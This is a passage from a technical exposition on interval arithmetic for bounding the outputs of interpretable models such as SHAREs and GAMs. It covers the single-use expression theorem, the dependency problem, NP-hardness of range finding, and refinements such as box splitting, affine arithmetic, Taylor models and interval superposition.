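The same steps work when the curves come from data. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar trained a SHARE on simulated data about heating water that starts out as ice. The inputs are the mass m in grams, the starting temperature t₀ in degrees Celsius and the energy E in calories, and the output is the final temperature t. One of the formulas that their program found is

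t = s₁(E/m + s₂(t₀)),

with an R² of 0.999. The curve s₂ is close to a straight line, and after a small adjustment they replace it with 0.49t₀ + 7.39. The curve s₁ rises to 0 °C, stays flat while the ice melts, rises to 100 °C, stays flat while the water boils away, and then rises again. From the figures that they report, the first flat part runs from about 7 to about 86 on the horizontal axis, and the temperature then climbs by about one degree per unit.

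Suppose 2 to 4 grams of ice starts at between −20 and −10 °C and receives between 100 and 200 calories. The energy per gram, E/m, is [100, 200] ÷ [2, 4] = [25, 100]. The straight line gives [−2.41, 2.49] for the starting temperature, so the sum is [22.59, 102.49]. Since s₁ never decreases, its lowest and highest values on this interval are at the endpoints. The lower endpoint is on the flat part, at 0 °C, and the upper endpoint is about 16 units past it, at about 16 °C. The model's final temperature therefore ranges from 0 to about 16 °C.

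The theorem guarantees that this is the model's exact range, apart from errors in reading the curve, but it does not correct errors in the model. With the physical constants used to simulate the data, the highest temperature is 15.3 °C, because each gram receives 100 calories, of which 5 warm the ice from −10 °C, 79.72 melt it, and the rest warm the water.

### Conditions

Van Emden and Moa's theorem applies to sets of any kind. If we could track every value that each component takes, the result would be exact even for discontinuous functions, as long as each variable occurred once and the inputs filled a box. (The next section covers inputs that don't fill one.) The other conditions are needed because interval arithmetic keeps only two endpoints for each set, and we have to be able to calculate them.

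Continuity allows two endpoints to describe a whole set of values. Suppose a curve assigns 0 to one category of material and 1 to another. Its interval is [0, 1], although it takes only those two values. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division still give the correct minimum and maximum, provided that no divisor's interval contains zero, but some values in between may be impossible. Applying a second curve can make the endpoints wrong as well. For example, subtracting 0.5 and squaring the result gives 0.25 for both categories, but interval arithmetic gives [0, 0.25], because the second curve reaches its minimum at 0.5, a value that neither category has. Shape functions built from decision trees change in steps, so they can cause the same problem.

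Kacprzyk and van der Schaar require only that shape functions be continuous and have extrema that are easy to identify. But their rules also allow division, which needs its own condition. Moore left division undefined when the divisor's interval contained zero. In Kearfott's example, [1, 2] ÷ [−3, 4], the usual formula gives the divisor's reciprocal as an interval from 1/4 to −1/3, whose lower end is above its upper end. The true results are all numbers up to −1/3 and all numbers from 1/4 upwards.

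Later versions of interval arithmetic allow such divisions, for example by returning the smallest interval that covers both pieces. This keeps the enclosure guarantee but can lose exactness. When x is between −1 and 1, the formula 1/(1/x) equals x wherever it has a value, so its outputs also lie between −1 and 1. But 1/x takes every value from −1 downwards and from 1 upwards, and the smallest interval covering both pieces is the whole number line. Taking the reciprocal again gives the whole line, which puts no bounds on the output even though x occurs only once.

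In a single-use expression, a warning that a divisor's interval contains zero is never false. If the intervals below the division are exact, the model divides by zero for some input in the box. When variables repeat, the warning can be false. The divisor x − x + 1, for instance, always equals 1, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 3] when x is between 0 and 2.

A program can check for division by zero and jumps as it evaluates a formula. IEEE's *Draft Standard For Interval Arithmetic* (2013) lets it attach a label, called a decoration, to each interval to track whether the operations so far were defined and continuous. If every operation was defined for all its possible inputs, the formula is defined everywhere on the box, and if every operation was also continuous, so is the formula.

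Finding the extrema of the curves can be the hardest part. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar suggest reading them from a plot, which works for a smooth curve but could miss a narrow spike between two plotted points. Their own shape functions are small neural networks, and Bassan and colleagues' hardness result for GAMs (see the first section) shows that finding the exact extrema of such curves can be intractable. Reading errors also carry through the formula. If two readings are each off by up to 0.1, their sum can be off by up to 0.2, and multiplying that sum by 10 raises the possible error to 2.

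The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. *Single Use Expressions, Optimizing Compilers, and Rounding* gives the example of a machine that keeps two digits after the decimal point. If one number is in [0.10, 0.13] and another is in [0.90, 0.93], their largest product is 0.1209. Ordinary rounding would make the upper endpoint 0.12, which is too low. Interval arithmetic programs therefore round outwards, lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up, which gives [0.09, 0.13]. The computed interval still contains the image but can be slightly wider. Real computers keep many more digits, so the difference is usually tiny. Hickey and colleagues name repeated variables as the main cause of overly wide intervals, ahead of rounding.

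The computer must also evaluate the single-use formula as written. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, sometimes rearrange formulas to make them run faster. The same notes on rounding give the example of 1/(1 + a/b), with a and b both in [10, 20]. As written, this formula gives the exact image, [1/3, 2/3]. A compiler might replace it with b/(a + b), which needs one division instead of two. The two formulas are equivalent for ordinary numbers, but the second contains b twice, so interval arithmetic gives the wider interval [0.25, 1].

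### Intervals that include infinity

Moore's theorem is about ordinary real numbers. Walster (2001) points out in *Moore's Single-Use-Expression Theorem on Extended Real Intervals* that it can fail in the extended real numbers, which include +∞ and −∞. Walster traces the failure to an asymmetry in division.

The formula 1/(1/x) shows how this kind of asymmetry can make interval arithmetic include values the formula never takes. Dividing 1 by either infinity gives 0, but dividing 1 by 0 could give either infinity, since 1/t grows without limit as t approaches 0 from above and falls without limit as t approaches it from below. If x ranges from 1 to +∞, including +∞ itself, the formula should have the same range, because it simplifies to x. Interval arithmetic first finds that 1/x ranges from 0 to 1, then has to divide 1 by every number in that interval, including 0. The interval doesn't show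 whether the 0 came from +∞ or −∞. To cover both possibilities, the result has to include −∞, even though the formula's values are all at least 1.

Walster extends the number system again, to R**, where division no longer has the asymmetry and the single-use theorem holds. Walster adds that programmers can easily implement these intervals within IEEE 754, the usual standard for computer arithmetic. The standard already distinguishes positive zero from negative zero, and Hickey and colleagues use its conventions so that dividing by a zero endpoint gives the infinity with the right sign.

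Hickey and colleagues also avoid treating infinity as a number. Their interval from 1 to +∞ contains exactly the real numbers from 1 upwards, and dividing by 0 contributes no values to the result. With these definitions, interval arithmetic gives the right answer for 1/(1/x) on this box. Anyone analysing a fitted model can usually ignore this issue, because it arises only if they allow an input without an upper or lower limit, such as any income above £100,000, or if a divisor's interval contains zero.

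### The cost of finding the range

Interval arithmetic visits each node of the tree once. Adding or subtracting two intervals takes two ordinary operations, and multiplying them takes at most four products and a few comparisons. The largest transparent SHARE with n inputs has 4n − 2 nodes, so the work grows in proportion to the number of inputs, not counting the search for each curve's extrema. One can do that search once in advance by listing every curve's peaks and troughs. Each new box then requires only comparing the curve's values at the two ends of the relevant stretch with the listed values inside it.

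Interval arithmetic visits fewer than 400 nodes for a transparent SHARE with 100 inputs. Trying out inputs takes far longer. Testing ten values of each input in a model with only ten inputs requires ten billion predictions, and the true maximum may still lie between the tested values. Testing only the corners of the box, where every input is at one of its endpoints, requires about 10³⁰ predictions for 100 inputs and can still miss the maximum, because a curve may peak inside an interval.

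A reader who then changes the interval of one input needs to recalculate only the nodes between that input and the top of the tree. In the largest SHARE with 100 inputs, this could be almost 200 nodes if the tree is one long chain, but only about 15 if it branches evenly.

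## What goes wrong when components share a variable

The exactness theorem works because components with disjoint variables can take any pair of values from their ranges. This fails for f = x + y and g = x − z, which share x. If all inputs are between 0 and 1, f can be 0 and g can be 1, but not at the same time. When f is 0, x and y are both 0, so g equals −z and can't be above 0.

Since f − g = y + z, f − g always lies between 0 and 2. Conversely, any pair with f in [0, 2], g in [−1, 1] and f − g in [0, 2] comes from some input. To find one, let x be the largest of 0, f − 1 and g. Then y = f − x and z = x − g both lie between 0 and 1.

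If we plot f horizontally and g vertically, the two ranges form a square with sides of length 2. The possible pairs fill all of it except a triangle at the top left and another at the bottom right, which together make up a quarter of the area. Interval arithmetic also includes the impossible pairs in those triangles. The false maximum of f − g comes from the bottom right corner, and the false minimum comes from the top left.

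The missing corners affect only some operations. The sum f + g is lowest at the bottom left corner and highest at the top right. Both corners are possible, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [−1, 3]. For the product, interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] instead of [−1, 2], because f × g equals −2 only at the missing bottom right corner.

### The dependency problem

This widening is called the dependency problem. *An Interval Extension Based on Occurrence Grouping* (Araya, Neveu and Trombettoni, 2011) explains that interval arithmetic treats two occurrences of a variable as if they were independent variables. For x between 0 and 1, it gives x − x the interval [−1, 1], the same as for x − y with both variables between 0 and 1, even though x − x is always 0.

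Dawood and Dawood (2019), in *A Logical Formalization of the Notion of Interval Dependency*, call the problem a main drawback of interval methods. They complain that other writers only illustrate it with examples, and propose a definition in formal logic based on whether the choice of one value depends on the choice of another. Van Emden and Moa also make the idea precise, using a distribution function that records where a formula copies a variable.

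When two components depend only on the same variable, their possible pairs of values form a line or curve within the rectangle formed by their ranges. *How To Take Into Account Dependence Between the Inputs* (Ceberio, Ferson and colleagues, 2006) gives the example (x − 2)(x + 2) for x between 1 and 2. The factors range over [−1, 0] and [3, 4], and both intervals are exact. Multiplying them gives [−4, 0], but the product's actual range is [−3, 0]. A product of −4 would require the first factor to be −1, which happens only at x = 1, and the second to be 4, which happens only at x = 2.

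Interval arithmetic can give too wide a range when someone writes a square as a product. If x is between −1 and 2, it gives x·x the interval [−2, 4], because it treats the two factors as independent and multiplies −1 by 2. Squaring x as a single operation gives the exact interval, [0, 4]. On an interval where x doesn't change sign, such as [1, 2], both methods give the same answer.

In longer formulas, several such errors can add up. For x² − 2x + 1 with x between 1 and 2, interval arithmetic gives [1, 4] − [2, 4] + 1 = [−2, 3]. (*Single Use Expressions, Optimizing Compilers, and Rounding* uses this example but gives the lower end as −1 because of an arithmetic slip.) The formula equals (x − 1)², so its image is [0, 1]. The enclosure is five times as wide and includes negative numbers, although a square is never negative.

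### Rewriting the formula

Because the enclosure depends on how a formula is written, rewriting the formula can narrow it. Three ways of writing the last example give three different results for x between 1 and 2:

| Expression | Result of interval arithmetic |
|---|---|
| x² − 2x + 1 | [−2, 3] |
| x(x − 2) + 1 | [−1, 1] |
| (x − 1)² | [0, 1] |

Completing the square, as in the last row, works for every quadratic in one variable. Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Sriboonchitta, in *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact*, rewrite ax² + bx + c as a(x − p)² + q, with p = −b/(2a) and q = c − b²/(4a). For example, x(1 − x) becomes 1/4 − (x − 1/2)². If x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic on x(1 − x) gives [0, 1] × [0, 1] = [0, 1]. On 1/4 − (x − 1/2)² it gives the exact range, [0, 1/4], because x − 1/2 lies in [−1/2, 1/2] and its square in [0,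 1/4].

Another way to remove repetition is to divide by a shared variable. Kosheleva and colleagues rewrite x/(x + y) as 1/(1 + y/x), in which each variable occurs once. Grouping variables into a ratio also made the Doppler formula from an earlier section single-use. However, the new expression is undefined at x = 0, where the original equals 0 if y is not zero, so the rewriting is safe only on boxes that exclude x = 0.

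Factoring often helps too. For any intervals A, B and C, A × (B + C) lies within A × B + A × C, so taking out a common factor never widens this kind of sum. But factoring can widen the result if it splits a power. For x between −1 and 1, x² + x gives [0, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−1, 2], while x(x + 1) gives [−1, 1] × [0, 2] = [−2, 2]. The image is [−1/4, 2], which completing the square gives exactly.

A bad rewriting can widen the result without limit. Adding 50(x − x) to a formula leaves the function unchanged, but if x is between 0 and 1, it extends the enclosure by 50 in both directions. Michalak and Kreinovich (2013), in *Is It Possible to Have a Feasible Enclosure-Computing Method*, describe a more precise result by Koshelev. Given any interval that contains the image, one can write the function so that interval arithmetic returns exactly that interval, as long as at least one input can vary.

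### A polynomial that no rewriting can fix

For some functions, no rewriting makes interval arithmetic exact on every box. Which functions these are depends on the operations allowed. Hertling proved in 2002 that x² is one of them when only the four arithmetic operations are allowed. Kosheleva and colleagues therefore also allowed whole-number powers, minimums and maximums, and found that the simplest polynomial that still has no exact form is x³ − xy.

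The proof uses the fact that each allowed operation computes the endpoints of its result from the endpoints of its inputs by a piecewise rational rule, that is, by ordinary arithmetic, possibly with different formulas in different cases. Combining such rules gives another piecewise rational rule. So if some version of x³ − xy were exact on every box, the true minimum would also follow such a rule.

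Now let x range from 0 to 1 and fix y at a single value between 1 and 3. The derivative with respect to x is 3x² − y, which is zero at x = √(y/3). Substituting this value gives the minimum:

−(2/3) · y · √(y/3).

Because of the square root, no piecewise rational rule gives this minimum for every y from 1 to 3. Therefore, no version of the formula built from the allowed operations can be exact on all of these boxes.

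Kosheleva and colleagues show that x³ − xy is as simple as possible in four respects: it has two variables, two terms, degree three and only one term of that degree. A polynomial in one variable has a fixed list of peaks and troughs, so its minimum and maximum always follow a piecewise rational rule. A single term, such as 5x²y³, uses each variable once if powers are allowed. Finding the extremes of a quadratic only requires solving systems of linear equations, whose solutions involve no roots.

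A few lines of calculus are still enough to find the range of x³ − xy. The result doesn't cover formulas that use other operations, such as the arbitrary curves in a SHARE. But Kosheleva and colleagues cite a similar earlier theorem, that some function of three variables has no exact form even if formulas can use any smooth operations on one or two numbers. They leave open how to tell whether a given function has an exact form and how to find it.

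### When sharing is harmless

Some formulas with repeated variables need no rewriting. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives x + x³ the interval [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2]. This is exact, because both terms are lowest at x = 0 and highest at x = 1. For x/(1 + x), however, it gives [0, 1] ÷ [1, 2] = [0, 1], while the image is only [0, 1/2].

Both functions rise as x rises, so the difference comes from how each occurrence of x affects the result. Raising either x in x + x³ raises the result, but in x/(1 + x), raising the x in the numerator raises the result and raising the x in the denominator lowers it. Interval arithmetic gets its maximum of 1 for x/(1 + x) by setting x to 1 in the numerator and 0 in the denominator.

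To state the general condition, we give every occurrence of a variable its own name, so x + x³ becomes x₁ + x₂³. Each copy ranges over the original variable's interval. As in the exactness theorem, we assume that all curves are continuous and no divisor's interval contains zero.

Interval arithmetic is exact if, for each repeated variable, one of two conditions holds over the whole range of the copies: raising any copy never lowers the result, or raising any copy never raises it.

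The proof combines two facts that Araya and colleagues attribute to Moore. First, interval arithmetic gives the same result for the original formula and the copied one, because it uses only the variables' intervals. Since each variable appears only once in the copied formula, this result is exactly that formula's image. Second, a function that only rises or only falls with a variable has its extremes at the ends of that variable's interval.

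The copied formula reaches its maximum at some point. If raising the copies of x never lowers the result, we can move them all to the top of x's interval, and if raising them never raises the result, we can move them all to the bottom. Neither move lowers the result, so it is still the maximum. We can do the same for every other repeated variable, leaving the variables that occur once where they are. All copies of each variable are then equal, so this point is an input to the original formula, which therefore reaches the same maximum. The same argument with the directions reversed covers the minimum. Since the original formula is continuous, it also takes every value in between, which completes the proof.

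A reader can often check the condition by following each occurrence of the variable up the expression tree. Addition preserves the direction, while subtraction reverses it for the component being subtracted. A falling curve also reverses it. Multiplication preserves the direction if the other component is never negative and reverses it if the other component is never positive. If the other component can have either sign, this check does not determine the direction. The reader can find the signs from the intervals already calculated.

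This explains why interval arithmetic gives the exact range of x·y + y·z, from the previous section, when all inputs are between 0 and 1 but not on the other box. When the inputs are between 0 and 1, raising y never lowers either product. On the other box, x is positive and z is negative, so raising y raises x·y and lowers y·z.

The condition also applies to a GA2M, the additive model with terms in two variables. Suppose one term uses age and blood pressure, another uses age and cholesterol, and both rise with age at every value of the other input. Adding the ranges of the two terms then gives the exact range of their sum, even though they share age.

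Interval arithmetic can be exact even when this condition fails. For x between −1 and 1, both terms of x² + x⁴ fall and then rise, but interval arithmetic still gives the exact range, [0, 2], because both terms are lowest at 0 and highest at −1 and 1. In general, interval arithmetic is exact if and only if the copied formula reaches its minimum and its maximum at points where all copies of each variable agree.

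*Monotonicity and the Precision of Program Analysis* (Campion, Dalla Preda and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a program's output only rises or only falls with its inputs, an exact interval analysis of it exists for a broad class of inputs. For x/(1 + x) with x in [0, 1], such an analysis could evaluate the formula at the two endpoints, which gives [0, 1/2]. This analysis exists because of how the function behaves, but whether ordinary interval arithmetic is as precise depends on how the formula is written.

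Rule 2 is therefore stricter than necessary for finding ranges. It forbids xy + yz + xz, although interval arithmetic is exact for this formula whenever no input can be negative. However, a reader can check Rule 2 once, from the formula alone.

### How hard it is to find the exact range

When variables repeat and the condition fails, finding the exact range can be very hard. Gaganov proved in 1981 that finding the exact range of a polynomial on a box is NP-hard. *A bright side of NP-hardness of interval computations* (Traylor and Kreinovich, 1995) gives a slightly modified version of the proof, which turns a logic puzzle into a polynomial.

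The puzzle is a list of requirements such as "a or b or not c", each with two or three parts. The question is whether one can make every variable true or false so that all the requirements hold. This problem is known to be NP-hard. To build the polynomial, let each variable range from 0 to 1, with 0 for true and 1 for false. Replace "not a" with 1 − a, replace "or" with multiplication, and add up the requirements. For example, "a or b or not c" and "not a or c" become

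ab(1 − c) + (1 − a)c.

No product can be negative, so the sum is 0 only if every product contains a factor of 0, which means every requirement has at least one true part. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when the polynomial's minimum on the box is 0. This polynomial is 0 when a = 0 and c = 0, whatever the value of b, so making a and c true solves the puzzle. A fast method for finding the minimum of every such polynomial would also solve every such puzzle fast.

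Interval arithmetic is fast, but it cannot tell which puzzles have solutions. Consider the four requirements "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b", which cannot all hold. Their polynomial is

ab + a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b + (1 − a)(1 − b),

which equals 1 for all values of a and b. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 4], which wrongly leaves open the possibility of a solution.

One might hope that the problem stays easy if each variable occurs at most twice. Lorkowski, in *From Single to Double Use Expressions*, shows that it does not. There was some reason for optimism, because the corresponding logic puzzles are easy: if each variable occurs at most twice, one can eliminate the variables one at a time without making the puzzle longer. But Lorkowski proves that finding the range of a formula that uses each variable at most twice is NP-hard. The proof points to the variance, a standard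 measure of how spread out a set of numbers is:

V = (x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n − ((x₁ + … + xₙ)/n)².

Each variable occurs once in the first part and once in the second, and earlier work had shown that finding the range of V is NP-hard. Kreinovich and Kosheleva, in *Approximate Version of Interval Computation Is Still NP-Hard*, give a short proof based on the problem of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. For each number s in the list, one variable ranges from −s to s. The first part of V is largest when every variable is at an end of its range. The second part subtracts nothing only if the variables add up to zero. Both can happen together exactly when the list can be split evenly.

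For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the values 1, 2 and −3 add up to zero, so V reaches its highest conceivable value, 14/3. The numbers 1, 1 and 3 cannot be split into two groups with equal sums. The first part of V can reach 11/3, but the best choice, 1, 1 and −3, adds up to −1, so V reaches only 32/9. Trying every combination of signs is easy with three numbers, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰ combinations.

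The problem stays hard even if we accept a somewhat wider interval. Kreinovich and Kosheleva prove that, for any fixed number k, finding an enclosure at most k times as wide as the image is NP-hard. Their proof raises the variance to a high power, which turns the small gap between lists that can be split and lists that cannot into a factor greater than k. Kreinovich and Shary (2025), in *Estimating the range of a polynomial on an interval with relative accuracy*, use a relative accuracy ε instead and prove that the problem is NP-hard for every ε up to 1 and feasible for every ε above 1.

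It is also hard to keep the way a function is written from affecting its computed range. Michalak and Kreinovich prove that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can enclose the range of every formula and always give the same answer for two formulas for the same function. Their proof covers formulas that can use addition, subtraction, multiplication, minimums and maximums.

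Suppose there were such a method, and let u be the upper end of the interval it returns for the constant formula 0. There is a family of polynomials whose maximum on the box is either at most 0 or at least 1, and it is NP-hard to tell which. Take a polynomial p from this family and apply the method to max((u + 1)p, 0). If p is never positive on the box, this formula is another way of writing 0, so the upper end must again be u. If p reaches 1, the formula reaches at least u + 1, so the upper end must be at least u + 1. The method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem efficiently.

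These results are about the worst case. A model with few inputs, or one that meets the condition for harmless sharing, may still be easy to bound. But Rule 2 matters because once variables can occur twice, no known efficient method always finds the exact range.

### When the inputs are linked

Even a formula that uses each variable once can give misleading bounds if its inputs are linked, because some combinations of values within their ranges cannot occur. For example, body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so each variable occurs once, but height and weight are linked. Suppose the people in a dataset are between 1.5 and 2 metres tall, and each person's weight is within 15 kg of 100 × height − 100. The shortest people then weigh between 35 and 65 kg, and the tallest between 85 and 115 kg.

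Taken separately, height ranges over [1.5, 2] metres and weight over [35, 115] kg. Interval arithmetic then gives a body mass index from 35/4 = 8.75 to 115/2.25 ≈ 51.1. These extremes belong to a two-metre person who weighs 35 kg and a 1.5-metre person who weighs 115 kg, but the link between height and weight rules out both. With the link, the index ranges from 35/2.25 ≈ 15.6, at a height of 1.5 metres, to 85/2.89 ≈ 29.4, at 1.7 metres. The interval calculated without the link is about three times as wide as this true range.

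Interval arithmetic gives the exact range over the box, [8.75, 51.1], but the extra width can cause false alarms. Ceberio and colleagues describe this in nuclear engineering, where a safety check must show that a quantity such as temperature or pressure stays below a limit. Checking the whole box guarantees safety but can be too conservative, because experts often say that the extreme values cannot occur together.

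Assuming that the inputs are statistically independent, which a box does not do, can make the range too narrow rather than too wide. Ceberio and colleagues consider a sum of measurements whose errors all have the same limit. With 100 measurements and a limit of 1 on each error, the box allows a total error of up to 100. If the errors were independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1, the total would almost never exceed 35. But if the errors share a cause, such as a badly calibrated instrument, they can all be 1 at once, and the total can reach 100.

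Data preparation can also hide a link between inputs. Suppose a dataset has one column for x and another for w = x². The formula x − w uses two differently named inputs once each, so it satisfies the rules of Kacprzyk and van der Schaar. If x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. But the formula is really x − x², which uses x twice and has image [0, 1/4].

Ceberio and colleagues point out that giving each occurrence of a repeated variable its own name, and then requiring the copies to be equal, turns any formula into a single-use formula with linked inputs. For example, (x + y) − (x − z) becomes (x₁ + y) − (x₂ − z) with the link x₁ = x₂. Finding the exact range of a single-use formula is therefore NP-hard in general once its inputs can be linked, even by simple equations like this one.

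## Bounding outputs when variables are shared, in formulas and neural networks

Finding the exact range of a formula with repeated variables can be NP-hard, but people often need only a reasonably narrow enclosure, for instance to show that a dose stays below a safe limit. Several methods give narrower enclosures than interval arithmetic but take more computation. Some also work on neural networks, where nearly every unit depends on every input.

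### Cutting the box into pieces

The simplest method is to cut the box into smaller boxes, apply interval arithmetic to each one, and take the smallest interval that covers all the results. Within a small box, two occurrences of a variable can't take very different values, so treating them as independent widens the bounds less.

For x(1 − x) with x between 0 and 1, it is possible to work out exactly how much this helps. Cut the interval into n equal pieces, where n is even. On piece number k, x lies between (k − 1)/n and k/n, and 1 − x lies between 1 − k/n and 1 − (k − 1)/n. Neither factor is negative, so the upper end of the product is the product of the two upper ends:

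(k/n) × (1 − (k − 1)/n) = k(n + 1 − k)/n².

The numbers k and n + 1 − k always add up to n + 1, so their product is largest when they are as close to each other as possible. This happens at k = n/2 and k = n/2 + 1, the two pieces in the middle, where the upper end is

(n/2)(n/2 + 1)/n² = 1/4 + 1/(2n).

The true range is [0, 1/4]. Splitting the input interval into two pieces gives a bound of [0, 1/2], ten pieces give [0, 0.3] and 100 give [0, 0.255]. The lower end is exact, and doubling the number of pieces halves the error in the upper end.

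That takes little computation for one variable, but the amount grows exponentially with the number of variables. Cutting each of d variables into n pieces produces nᵈ boxes. With 100 pieces per variable, two variables give 10,000 boxes and ten give 10²⁰.

However, only the repeated variables need cutting. Once they are fixed, every other variable occurs once, and interval arithmetic is exact under the conditions given earlier. For example, in (x + y) − (x − z), cutting x alone into n pieces gives [−1/n, 2 + 1/n], which approaches the image, [0, 2], as n grows.

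A program can also stop working on pieces that cannot contain the maximum, a method called branch and bound. With ten pieces, the upper bound on x(1 − x) is at most 0.24 on each of the three pieces at either end. Since x = 1/2 gives 0.25, the program can discard those six pieces and subdivide only the middle four. In the worst case, the number of pieces still grows exponentially.

### Tracking each input's contribution

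Cutting makes the error smaller but leaves its cause in place. Affine arithmetic addresses the cause by recording how much of each value comes from which input. As Sharp and Jacobson (2022), in *Spelunking the Deep*, explain, it writes every value as a central number plus multiples of the symbols ε₁, ε₂ and so on. Each symbol stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1, and each input has its own. If x, y and z all range from 0 to 1, then

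x = 1/2 + ε₁/2, y = 1/2 + ε₂/2, z = 1/2 + ε₃/2.

The two components of (x + y) − (x − z) become

x + y = 1 + ε₁/2 + ε₂/2

x − z = ε₁/2 − ε₃/2.

Subtracting the second from the first gives 1 + ε₂/2 + ε₃/2. The symbol for x cancels, as x itself does in the formula. Each remaining symbol can change the result by at most 1/2, so the range is exactly [0, 2]. Affine arithmetic is exact for any formula that only adds, subtracts and multiplies by constants, however often its variables repeat.

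Multiplying two such forms produces products of symbols, which the format does not allow. The usual rule replaces these products with one new symbol, whose coefficient is large enough to cover them. For x(1 − x), the factors are 1/2 + ε₁/2 and 1/2 − ε₁/2, and their product is 1/4 − ε₁²/4. The rule replaces the last term with ε₄/4, which gives [0, 1/2]. This is half as wide as the [0, 1] from interval arithmetic but twice as wide as the image, because ε₄ ranges over [−1, 1] while ε₁² stays within [0, 1].

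The same rule can make affine arithmetic worse than interval arithmetic. For xy, affine arithmetic gives 1/4 + ε₁/4 + ε₂/4 + ε₄/4, which ranges over [−1/2, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0, 1], because each variable occurs once. A program can run both methods and keep the overlap of the two intervals, since both contain the true range.

Affine arithmetic replaces a curve with a nearby straight line plus a new symbol multiplied by the largest gap between them. Between 0 and 1, the line x − 1/8 is never more than 1/8 away from x². So x² becomes x − 1/8 + ε₄/8, and x − x² becomes 1/8 − ε₄/8, which gives the exact range, [0, 1/4]. The same function written as x(1 − x) gave [0, 1/2], so the bounds still depend on how the formula is written.

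Sharp and Jacobson compared these methods on neural networks that describe three-dimensional shapes. Such a network takes a point in space and outputs a number whose sign shows whether the point is inside the shape. If the output provably stays positive along part of a line of sight, that part does not meet the surface, and a program drawing the shape can skip it. The stretches that the program could skip were typically about 75 times as long with affine arithmetic as with interval arithmetic.

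Affine arithmetic was more precise but much slower, taking 95 times as long as running the network, compared with 2.4 times for interval arithmetic. Every nonlinear unit adds a symbol, so a network with eight layers of 32 units accumulates 224 of them before its last step. A faster version, which keeps the inputs' symbols and merges all the others into one, took 4.7 times as long as running the network. It gave looser bounds than the full version but drew images fastest, about 34 times as fast as interval arithmetic.

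### Taylor models and interval superposition

Taylor models replace the straight line with a polynomial in the inputs, plus an interval that covers the remaining error. For x(1 − x), a polynomial of degree two leaves no error. However, the program must then find the range of the polynomial, which can be hard. Taylor models work best on small boxes, where a polynomial can approximate a function closely.

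Zha, Villanueva and Houska (2016), in *Interval Superposition Arithmetic*, give an example of what can happen on a large box. For the function

exp(sin x₁ + sin x₂ cos x₂),

with x₁ between 0 and 10 and x₂ between 0 and 20, Taylor models gave bounds more than ten million times as wide as the image. Using polynomials of higher degree made the result worse.

Their own method cuts each variable's interval into N pieces and stores one interval for each piece, rather than listing every combination of pieces. It encloses the function at a given point by adding the stored intervals for the pieces that contain the point. It finds an upper bound on the function over the whole box by adding the highest stored value for each variable. With ten variables and 100 pieces each, the program stores 1,000 intervals, which together describe 10²⁰ small boxes.

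Adding two functions only requires adding their stored intervals. Multiplication and nonlinear functions can mix the variables, so the result is no longer a sum of separate contributions. The method then widens the intervals to cover the difference. A separable function, which is a sum of functions of one variable each, needs no such widening. Zha and colleagues prove that the error for these functions shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of pieces per variable. For the sum of ten terms of the form x(1 − x), each with its own variable, the upper bound with 100 pieces per variable is 2.55, and the true maximum is 2.5.

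On the exponential function above, interval superposition with 100 pieces gave an enclosure 1.62 times as wide as the image. This is narrower than the Taylor models' enclosures, but only slightly better than ordinary interval arithmetic. Sines and cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the exponent lies in [−2, 2], and interval arithmetic gives an enclosure about 1.70 times as wide as the image. Replacing sin x₂ cos x₂ with the equivalent ½ sin(2x₂) lets each variable occur only once, which makes interval arithmetic exact. Interval superposition had a clearer advantage in a second test, in which Zha and colleagues repeatedly applied a complicated function of three variables. Its enclosures were much narrower than those from both interval arithmetic and Taylor models.

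### Confining shared variables to one component

Sharing often affects only part of a formula. Suppose that the variables x₁ to x_k influence the output only through one intermediate value, a:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = F(a(x₁, …, x_k), x_{k+1}, …, xₙ).

In *When Can We Reduce Multi-Variable Range Estimation Problem to Two Fewer-Variable Problems?*, Lorkowski, Kosheleva and colleagues point out that finding the range of a formula F splits into two smaller tasks when one part of it, *a*, shares no variables with the rest. The first task is to find the range of *a*, and the second is to find the range of F, treating *a* as an ordinary variable. The split loses no precision because the two parts have no variables in common.

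In x(1 − x)y + z, for example, x occurs twice, but only inside x(1 − x). Completing the square gives the exact range of that component, [0, 1/4]. The rest of the formula uses y and z once each, so interval arithmetic can then compute the exact range of the whole formula. The same method works for the Doppler formula from an earlier section, because it depends on the two speeds only through their ratio.

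Suppose a model has 20 inputs grouped into ten pairs, and each pair appears in only one component, where its inputs may repeat. Cutting every input into 100 pieces would produce 10⁴⁰ boxes for the whole model, but working pair by pair requires only 10 × 100² = 100,000. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the size of the largest group of variables, not with the size of the model.

This suggests a milder version of Rule 2, in which a variable can repeat within a component as long as it appears in no other component. A GA2M satisfies it if no input appears in more than one term. A reader can then find the highest and lowest values of each term on its plot or heat map, and add the highs and the lows separately to bound their sum.

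The way a formula is written can hide a suitable group. The formula x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ uses x₃ twice, but it equals (x₁ + x₂)x₃, so x₁ and x₂ affect the output only through their sum. Lorkowski and colleagues found a test for such groups that uses partial derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. If x₁ and x₂ affect the output only through a single quantity a, both of their derivatives include the effect of a on the output as a factor. Dividing one derivative by the other cancels that factor, so the ratio cannot depend on any variable outside the group. In this example, both derivatives equal x₃, so their ratio is 1.

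The formula xy + yz + xz fails the test. Its derivatives with respect to x and y are y + z and x + z, and their ratio depends on z. For each of the other two pairs, the ratio likewise depends on the remaining variable, so no pair can be split off into its own subformula.

Testing every possible group would take exponential time, but Lorkowski and colleagues give an algorithm that finds one, if it exists, in a number of steps proportional to n³. They count each differentiation and each check that two formulas agree as one step. They prove only locally that a function passing the test has the required form, so the proof may not cover the whole box.

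### Interval bound propagation

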